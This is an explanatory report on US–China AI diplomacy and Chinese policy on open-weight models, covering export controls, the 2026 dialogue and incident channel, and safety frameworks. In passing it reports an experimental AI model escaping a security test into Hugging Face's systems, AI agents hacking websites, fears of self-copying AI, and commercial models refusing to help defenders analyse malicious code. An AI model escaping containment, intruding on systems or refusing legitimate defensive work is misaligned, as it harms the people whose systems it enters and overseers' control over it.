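# US–China AI talks and Chinese policy on open-weight models

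## Open-weight models and what a government can control

The United States and China have held government talks on artificial intelligence since 2024, and in September 2026 they set up a standing dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Over the same period, Chinese companies became the main suppliers of powerful AI models that anyone can download and run. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives as examples Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

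Writing in The Wire China in 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper say that Chinese policymakers hope open-weight models will speed up industrial modernisation and soften the effect of American limits on chip exports, while American officials fear losing their technological lead. Whether talks between the two governments can change what Beijing lets its companies publish depends partly on diplomacy and partly on the technical fact that a developer who publishes a model gives up nearly all control over it.

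### Weights, and who holds them

A large AI model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output is close to what the developer wants. Kimi K3 has at least two trillion of them. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Building a leading model, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey published that February.

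The same survey lists seven degrees of access to a model. In the first four, the customer never receives the weights, so the model counts as closed. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through its own application. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers on the provider's terms. OpenAI also let API customers adjust GPT-5. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1, the customer gets the weights themselves. People often call such models "open source", but the term is imprecise because most developers keep back the training data and code, and some attach conditions to the licence, as Meta did with its Llama models. The last two degrees cover the rarer releases that include data and code.

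Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Someone else might, with little effort, fine-tune it to stop refusing to help with a cyberattack. Distillation doesn't require the weights. A developer collects another model's outputs and trains its own model on them to reproduce some of the other's ability. Closed models can therefore be distilled too, since every paying customer sees their outputs.

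A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it or upload it elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but users who prefer the old one can keep using it. National borders do little to stop models from spreading. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Loke and Casper report that 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

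A government can press the developer of a closed model to shut off access to it. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration recently pressed Anthropic to disable access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Nobody can disable access to Kimi K3 worldwide, because its weights are on computers that Moonshot cannot identify.

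*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies which safeguards a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights. For models of moderate risk, developers normally check who their users are, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor where the model runs. These safeguards only work while the developer stands between the user and the model, which it no longer does after publication. The co-authors include staff of Z.ai, which publishes open weights and so has little reason to exaggerate the loss. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and has no commercial stake in the question, draws the same contrast between models a developer controls and models it has published.

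Some of this loss is also what users like about open models. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to look at some of the malicious code. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A government that restricts open weights also takes that option away from defenders.

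### Where a state can step in

A government can act before a model exists by limiting the chips, data or computing used to train it. Computing is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An American executive order of 2023 set a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest Chinese training runs use about 2×10²⁵, a fifth of that, according to the Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). For open models, data may matter more than computing. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, so fine-tuning cannot simply reactivate it. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, though they add that a user can still supply the missing information when using the model.

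A government can also test models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for evaluating high-risk frontier models (frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability of the day). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests open models, including DeepSeek's. In 2025, China's cyberspace regulator urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws. A Chinese government-affiliated think tank also examined 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. These measures do not form a common rule, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standards for releasing advanced models openly.

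Publication is the last point at which a government can keep a model's weights from spreading. As a middle course between releasing the weights openly and withholding them, a developer can show the model to vetted testers first, sell API access while it waits for the results, or let only approved users download the model. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 to require export licences for the weights of some of the most advanced models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that covered certain weights, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported, but the rule applied to closed models, and the department withdrew it that May.

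A government has narrower control over models hosted abroad. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so many customers rent them from a cloud company instead of running them on their own machines. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud. Under the October draft, a Chinese company that deploys a covered model overseas would be exporting technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But if the licence permits, a foreign cloud company can download public weights and host them without involving any Chinese party that Beijing could regulate.

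A government can still control how an open-weight model is used when the computers or the users are in its country. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that this control is stronger than people assume, because most users need a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can apply to all of those. The article concedes that a ban would not apply to offshore facilities. It would probably keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses, but it would do much less to stop a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, which are the users most able to run a very large model on their own hardware.

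Beijing therefore has most of its influence over a Chinese model before its developer releases the weights, while Washington has most of its influence afterwards, within US jurisdiction. To keep a Chinese model from ever becoming public, Washington has to persuade Beijing in advance.

### The offices that decide

That means persuading several offices in Beijing. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses technology exports and maintains the export catalogue, a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It has added to the list regularly since 2001. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly proposed the October changes. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and data. It also defines "important data", roughly any data whose leak could endanger security, the economy or social stability, and the draft singles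 out models trained on such data.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning commission, has influence through security reviews of foreign investment. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. MOFCOM looked into the sale, the commission then led a security review, and the parties had to undo the deal. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework but has no such power. The framework, whose third version came out on 14 September 2026, advises model developers and open-source communities on matters such as disclosing risks and naming prohibited uses. Its advice is not binding unless a regulator adopts it.

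On the American side, the White House sets overall policy and issues executive orders, such as the one in June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with China. The Commerce Department handles export licences for chips, wrote the short-lived rule on weights, and houses the testing centre. When CNBC asked Bessent about approvals for around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, he said he knew nothing about them and that such decisions were Commerce's, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

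In China, too, the officials who negotiate on AI have been separate from those who license exports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation at the first US–China government meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That department does not run the export catalogue, so even a willing negotiator can do little more than take a request to another ministry, which has its own reasons for accepting or refusing it.

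### What would count as a change

"Chinese policy" on open-weight models can mean three separate things. Officials make statements: a Commerce Ministry spokesperson promised in October, in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, that the new controls would keep AI controllable and still encourage open-source development. Agencies issue rules that bind companies. And developers publish weights or hold them back. Movement in one need not bring movement in the others. Officials can go on praising openness while companies keep their best models closed because API access earns more money. A licence requirement can come into force and make no difference to what appears on Hugging Face, if the ministry grants every application. A draft rule counts as a statement until it takes effect, however exact its wording. (The October draft is a mixed case, because a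 duty to register exports applied at once.)

Finding a change on any of these levels is easier than finding its cause. To credit one to the talks takes evidence on four points:

1. The matter came up in the talks.
2. The change came afterwards.
3. Its content fits what the other side asked for.
4. No domestic or commercial motive explains it as well.

The US and Chinese governments publish little of what they discuss, so evidence about their talks is often thin. American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the agenda for the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, but Loke and Casper note that neither side confirmed it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the November meeting to include an exchange on testing advanced models before release. That exchange could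 easily cover open-weight models, but it could also leave them out.

The timing of a Chinese rule doesn't prove much about whether a summit led to it. Trump and Xi met in May and September 2026, with further meetings due in November and December, so nearly any Chinese rule from that year follows a summit by a few weeks or months. Ministries also spend a long time drafting, so the date that matters is when drafting began, which outsiders seldom learn.

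The third test is needed because pressure can produce a change that nobody asked for. In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold to an American buyer. Beijing then added algorithms to its export-control catalogue, which gave it a say over any sale. American pressure very likely contributed to that decision, but the decision was not a concession.

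Motive is the hardest of the four to judge, because there is nearly always a domestic reason for a change. ChinaTalk classifies much of the October draft as protecting Chinese intellectual property, which Beijing would want with or without a dialogue. The test is therefore whether the domestic reason explains the change, including its timing and details, just as well as the talks do. This test will miss some real influence, because talks may strengthen officials who already wanted stricter testing and still get no credit. But a looser test would credit diplomacy with almost any change that followed a summit.

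In an invented case, American negotiators ask China in March to have every large open-weight model tested for thirty days before publication to see how well it can write malicious software. In April, criminals use a fine-tuned Chinese model to shut down a hospital network in Chengdu. In June, the cyberspace regulator orders the same tests. Lantern, a Chinese developer, has kept its newest model closed and sells API access to it, a decision it announced in February.

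Lantern's decision had nothing to do with the talks, since it came before the request and is profitable. The regulator's order is harder to attribute. It came after the Americans raised the matter, and its content matches what they raised. But the attack that took down a hospital network gave the regulator its own reason to require testing, so the order as a whole can't be attributed to the talks. The attack does not explain the thirty days, though. If a Chinese draft from February had provided for ten days, the other twenty could reasonably be attributed to the talks.

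## What the two governments have discussed and agreed since 2023

There is little public evidence that the two governments have discussed open-weight models. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement after the Beijing summit of May 2026 does not mention them, nor do the state news agency Xinhua's accounts of the meetings in Washington that September and in Shenzhen that November. The two sides have put in writing a dialogue, a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and an older sentence about nuclear weapons.

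### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Discussions on AI began on 15 November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, during that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings. The leaders spent most of the summit on other matters, including fentanyl, Taiwan and restoring contact between the two militaries. The White House wrote afterwards that they saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through government talks, and the Chinese side listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. Neither government announced a joint pledge to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, which press reports had predicted before the summit.

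The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. American officials had said in advance that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. Washington reported afterwards that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that the Americans had complained about misuse of the technology, including by China. Beijing reported that its delegation had complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued for the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

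Those accounts are too short and general to show whether anyone in Geneva raised open-weight models. American officials had little reason at the time to rank open-weight models among their main worries about Chinese AI, because the best-known ones in early 2024 were American, Meta's Llama above all, and DeepSeek did not release R1 until January 2025.

At their last meeting during Biden's presidency, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, a pledge that reporters had expected a year earlier. The two governments recorded it in closely matching words and added that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The nuclear pledge covered only weapons that the two governments control, so it required no company to change a product. A limit on open-weight models, by contrast, would have to apply to Moonshot,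 Alibaba and every other developer that publishes them.

### Twenty-eight months without a round

After Geneva the two governments held no formal AI talks until September 2026. The second Trump administration took office in January 2025 and spent much of its first year in a tariff war with China. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 to settle a trade truce, and the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI only as one of several fields in which the two countries could cooperate. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner described the talks planned for September as the first on AI under Trump.

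During those months, Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models, beginning with DeepSeek's R1 in the week Trump took office. Beijing allowed this while no official AI dialogue was running. If the dialogue has influenced Chinese policy on open weights, it did so in the summer of 2026 or later, unless the influence came through informal contacts that left no public trace.

### Beijing, May 2026

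Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials have repeated since. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Xinhua's account, he spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but did not name a particular risk or kind of model.

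Guo's statement does not support the unconfirmed American report that misuse of open-source tools was on the summit's agenda. South China Morning Post (2026) linked the planned dialogue to a similar subject, worries in both countries about misuse as powerful systems spread, but this is the newspaper's description, not either government's.

The American report may still be right, since officials often tell reporters what they intend to raise. But a topic that one side plans to raise at a summit can be missing from the result, as happened with the nuclear pledge that the press had predicted for Woodside. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the leaders skipped the topic or disagreed about it.

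After Beijing, the two governments also gave AI to different negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the earlier round followed the habits of diplomacy and scientific exchange, while under the new arrangement the trade teams did most of the coordinating, as Reuters reported. The analysis predicts that this change will move the dialogue towards export controls and the governance of models.

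The change could matter a good deal for open-weight models. The Chinese trade team answers to He Lifeng, a vice-premier who outranks the commerce minister. Unlike the Foreign Ministry's team in Geneva, he could press the office that licenses exports. The drawback is that trade negotiators look for things to exchange. If Beijing wanted to restrict some model weights for its own reasons, it would now have a motive to delay the restriction until Washington offered something in return.

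In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation at talks before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, and that the participants and agenda had not been settled. Asia Times (2026) predicted that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would come first when the presidents met. Intellectual property could include the distillation of American models, but that complaint is about how Chinese companies train their models, whether or not they release the weights.

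According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington was interested because it was afraid of losing, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. If officials in Beijing agreed, they had little reason to offer limits on the free models that presumably help attract such partners.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

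He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on Sunday 20 September. Most of the Chinese account concerns trade. Despite its title, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, which states that the teams held dialogues on the subject.

Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents, according to the American report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Another American report, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), describes the US proposal as an alert system for incidents serious enough to count as national security threats. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, treats the New York meeting as the first round of the new dialogue and reports that the two teams agreed there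 on the channel and on another round before the end of the year.

Four days later Xi and Trump talked at the White House. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have more room to cooperate, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He suggested continuing the AI dialogue, exchanging views on risks and benefits, and jointly preventing misuse, and he wanted humans to keep control of the technology. Trump answered that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. Xinhua's account comes closest to open-weight models in its mention of misuse, but that term also covers many other problems, from fraud to surveillance, and Xi did not connect it with how developers release their models.

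The White House issued its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry gave its own account of the outcomes. The table compares their wording on AI, using the American text as Stan and Berkowitz report it and the Chinese text as the news agency AFP quotes it in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
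|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" |

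The commitments match almost word for word, which is good evidence that the two sides negotiated them, but the name for the technology differs. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the White House announced that Xi had accepted the term, but the Foreign Ministry kept writing "AI". By November, Xinhua was using "super intelligence" when it reported Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" when it reported Xi's. The choice of term makes no practical difference, but it is a small, checkable case in which Washington announced something as agreed and Beijing's own wording did not reflect it.

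The agreed purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views. The quoted wording doesn't require either country to test, report on or withhold a model. It also doesn't mention open weights, though "risks and benefits" is broad enough for either side to raise them. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

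Washington then set its own limits. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan quotes him. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A government with this position can hardly propose a shared rule on releasing model weights. It could ask China to restrict Chinese developers, but it would have to offer something other than matching restrictions in return.

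### The incident channel

The channel is meant to keep an incident or a misunderstanding from growing into a national security crisis. It is the most concrete item in the September texts, but it was not yet working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments had so far relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

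The White House text also does not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in The Straits Times whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, considered the possibility of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents had recently hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. He wrote that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A direct line would help in that situation, because the company running the agents can find out what they did and stop them.

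The line would be less useful for incidents involving an open-weight model. Suppose a criminal group in a third country runs a modified copy of Kimi K3 against an American power company. Moonshot would have no record of what the group did and could not switch the copy off. Beijing could tell Washington only that it was not behind the attack, though that reassurance might be worth having when tensions are high. The call would not give the United States a say in what Moonshot publishes next, but after a run of such calls American officials would have something specific to complain about.

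### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent spoke at a dinner in New York for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He expected progress in Shenzhen on the alert channel, on sharing practices for testing advanced models before release, and on ways of keeping human judgement in command.

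At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, science and culture and for careful handling of differences, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Phoenix TV's report attributes no remarks about AI to him.

Of the subjects American officials have named publicly, testing before release is the most relevant to open-weight models, because nobody can recall these models once they are released. But Bessent spoke of exchanging practices, which two groups of testers could do without any company changing its plans, and he did not suggest that a bad result should stop a release. Three people who knew of the preparations told Reuters that other talks would deal with misuse, VOA reported. Those talks could also include open models, but the public description does not mention them either.

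Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly after Washington had tightened its chip controls again. Xinhua's report of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), contains one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation. The two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

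Yang and Wang do not mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel, testing, military decisions or open-weight models. The American side had not published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* names Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among the Americans in the room. The Chinese side included Xi, He Lifeng, the foreign and finance ministers, and Zheng Shanjie, who heads the planning commission that reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus. UDN names nobody from the Cyberspace Administration or the Commerce Ministry, which had published its draft on model exports the month before. That makes a detailed discussion of the draft less likely, but it doesn't rule the subject out, because He Lifeng could have spoken on export licences himself.

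### What only Trump and Bessent have reported

In the days after the meeting, the two Americans described agreements that do not appear in the Chinese account. Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi both thought at least some minimal limits on superintelligence would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (Zhang, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). UDN reported that he told Fox News he and Xi wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules.

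By the next day, this was being described at the White House as "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump's answer to NBC suggests that this is because the two leaders have not discussed what a minimal limit would be, and so have not agreed on one.

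Still, the announcement was a slight change of tone for a president who had resisted guardrails in September. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that he had also declared himself against "any form of globalist regulation" at APEC that same week.

*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, attributes the remark about guardrails to Trump and cites no Chinese official confirming it. The article quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Someone who holds that view would scrutinize any request to hold back China's open models, because those models help reduce that advantage.

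Bessent made the more specific claim on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he also said AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. Neither government has explained which operations would count as major, how much human involvement would be enough, or how either would check on the other.

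VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. As Bessent describes it, the agreement is much broader than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much less certain, because both governments put the Lima sentence in writing. Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but also with Xi having said nothing about the military. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration in Shenzhen on reducing nuclear risks, but no public text includes the understanding on military AI.

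None of these statements mentions open-weight models. The term "joint guardrails" is vague enough that it might one day include rules on releasing them. The military understanding would not cover their release, because it concerns how armed forces use AI.

### The round reported for 27 November

According to the September texts, another exchange was due by or in November, but it is unclear whether the Shenzhen summit counted as that exchange. UDN reported in advance that both sides had confirmed a separate round for 27 November and that the trade teams were meeting in person and online to prepare for it. No other outlet appears to have given that date. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month, which suggests that the summit had not counted.

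News searches in Chinese and English have found no report that the 27 November meeting took place. The delegations may have met quietly, postponed the round or never fixed the date. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss the matter at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The Caixin article, an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, suggests that the two governments use that next round to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He points out that a system for reporting incidents only begins to work once something has gone wrong. Pre-release duties could reach open-weight models in time. Abiri, an outside commentator, proposed them as the next subject in late November, which suggests that the two sides had not yet discussed them, as far as the public knew.

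### How much the silence proves

Each government writes its own account of a meeting and chooses what to include. Both governments recorded the sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima and the incident channel in Washington, so there is little doubt that they agreed on those commitments. If only one government reports a commitment, readers learn what that government wants known. The claim may still be true, as Bessent's may be, but nobody can hold Beijing to a commitment that only Washington has reported.

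The silence about open weights is fairly strong evidence that the two sides have reached no agreement on them. Trump announced guardrails that had no content, so he would probably also have announced a promise from Xi to restrict the Chinese models that worry American officials, unless the deal required secrecy. The silence is much weaker evidence about what they discussed. If Bessent asked He Lifeng in New York to keep the largest models off Hugging Face and was refused, neither man had a reason to publicize the exchange.

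The Commerce Ministry's draft appeared in October, between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, so it could reflect American influence. But no American request has been published, so nobody outside the talks can check whether Beijing gave the United States something it had asked for. Outsiders could check if an agenda or a delegate's account were published, or if a Chinese official cited the dialogue when explaining the rule.

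## Chinese official statements, laws and standards on open models

Chinese leaders praise open-source AI in speeches and plans, and the national standards committee lists its dangers in technical guidance, but none of this is binding on companies that publish models. The main binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to companies that offer a service to the public, so they may not cover a developer who only publishes weights. The export licence that the Commerce Ministry proposed in October 2026 would fill part of this gap if it takes effect.

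### The 2023 rules on public services

The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services cover companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that a provider may have to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. After launch, Zhao said, it has to police content, protect users and label AI-generated material. The provider also has duties concerning the training data and its annotation (the labels people attach to examples), and regulators may inspect both the data and the algorithms.

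A developer who only publishes weights can argue that these obligations don't apply, because, as Zhao says, releasing weights may not clearly count as a public service. If a laboratory in Hangzhou uploads a model to Hugging Face but runs no app of its own, and a company in Shanghai builds a public tutoring service on it, the Shanghai company is the provider. It would have to go through the assessment, and inspectors could ask it about training data it never saw. The laboratory would probably have no obligations to the regulator, and the Measures would not cover a user in Brazil who downloaded the same file.

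Few large developers are in the laboratory's position. Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen's weights but also offers the model to the Chinese public as a service, which allows regulators to review how it was trained. However, Zhao's account mentions no rule that obliges a developer to wait for this review before uploading the weights. The existing rules are most developed on political censorship and monitoring, as Graham Webster of Stanford University notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Mark MacCarthy argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that officials could easily adapt the same review to safety.

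Officials don't need a specific rule to stop a release. Webster is certain that the government could stop one by legal or other means, so he infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that it did not see any of them as an unacceptable risk. That may not follow, because officials could also have let a release pass without examining it closely.

A broader AI law might specify what obligations publishers of model weights have to the state. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on such legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

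### The plans, and Xi's speech in Shanghai

Government plans tell ministries and local officials what to encourage, but they do not bind developers. The 2021 five-year plan encouraged institutions to publish their code to speed up scientific and technological progress, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes that plan's promise to help countries of the Global South strengthen their AI capabilities.

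A new five-year plan began in 2026. In his speech at that year's conference on 17 July, Xi mentioned the plan and AI Plus but did not connect either with open source.

Xi's speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), is the most authoritative recent statement on the subject. He began his recommendations with openness, urging countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He said next that AI had to be secure and controllable, and that keeping it always under human control would take laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also objected to countries that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others, presumably referring to American chip controls. Near the end, he returned to control and called for constantly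 refined measures to prevent its loss.

"Open source" in this speech covers more than model weights. Webster and The Strategist both trace the Chinese phrase, *kaiyuan kaifang* or "open source and openness", to a 2017 AI plan, written before today's language models existed. State media then applied it to cloud computing and data sets, and Xinhua used it in March 2026 for AI chip architecture. The Strategist adds that Chinese does not separate open source from open weights as English-speaking specialists now do. Beijing could therefore honour the slogan with published research, tools and smaller models while companies withheld the weights of their strongest models.

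In a statement quoted by The Strategist, the chair of the intergovernmental meeting held alongside the conference called an open-source ecosystem an important path to inclusive development but asked governments to respect companies' own choices on matters such as intellectual property. This too leaves Chinese developers room to close their best models without defying official policy.

Xi also said that, over five years, China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, set up cooperation centres with six international groupings, including the African Union and BRICS, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. He did not promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing models.

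### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Asia Times' count of 28 partners probably leaves out China. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier. The UN secretary-general attended the signing, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

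The organisation's stated aim is to close the gap in AI between rich and developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to provide development finance before Washington offered an alternative. A bank has to arrange money for each project, but they point out that the organisation's members already have the benefit of AI because anyone can download the models.

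They also quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who expects countries that build on free Chinese models to adopt Chinese technical standards too. If officials expect the same, they have a reason to keep good models freely available. Homeland Security Newswire raises the opposite possibility, that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. Beijing might keep a powerful model off public sites and supply it to the institution's members under conditions. No report suggests that Beijing has decided to do this, and it could not ration models that are already public.

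The organisation also gives Beijing a place to work on rules outside its talks with Washington. The 2026 framework from the standards committee TC260 names the organisation as a platform for building a global AI governance system.

### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 writes its frameworks under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, so they are a fairly good guide to the regulator's worries. It published the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September 2024, four months after the Geneva talks, but presented it as carrying out a global initiative that Xi had put forward in 2023. According to the Straits Times, the committee could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The rest was closer to a declaration of principles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases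 Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs attributes the revision partly to small open-source models, which had made AI easier to obtain. TC260 now described a sudden leap in intelligence that would come before the AI sought power, and it added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI.

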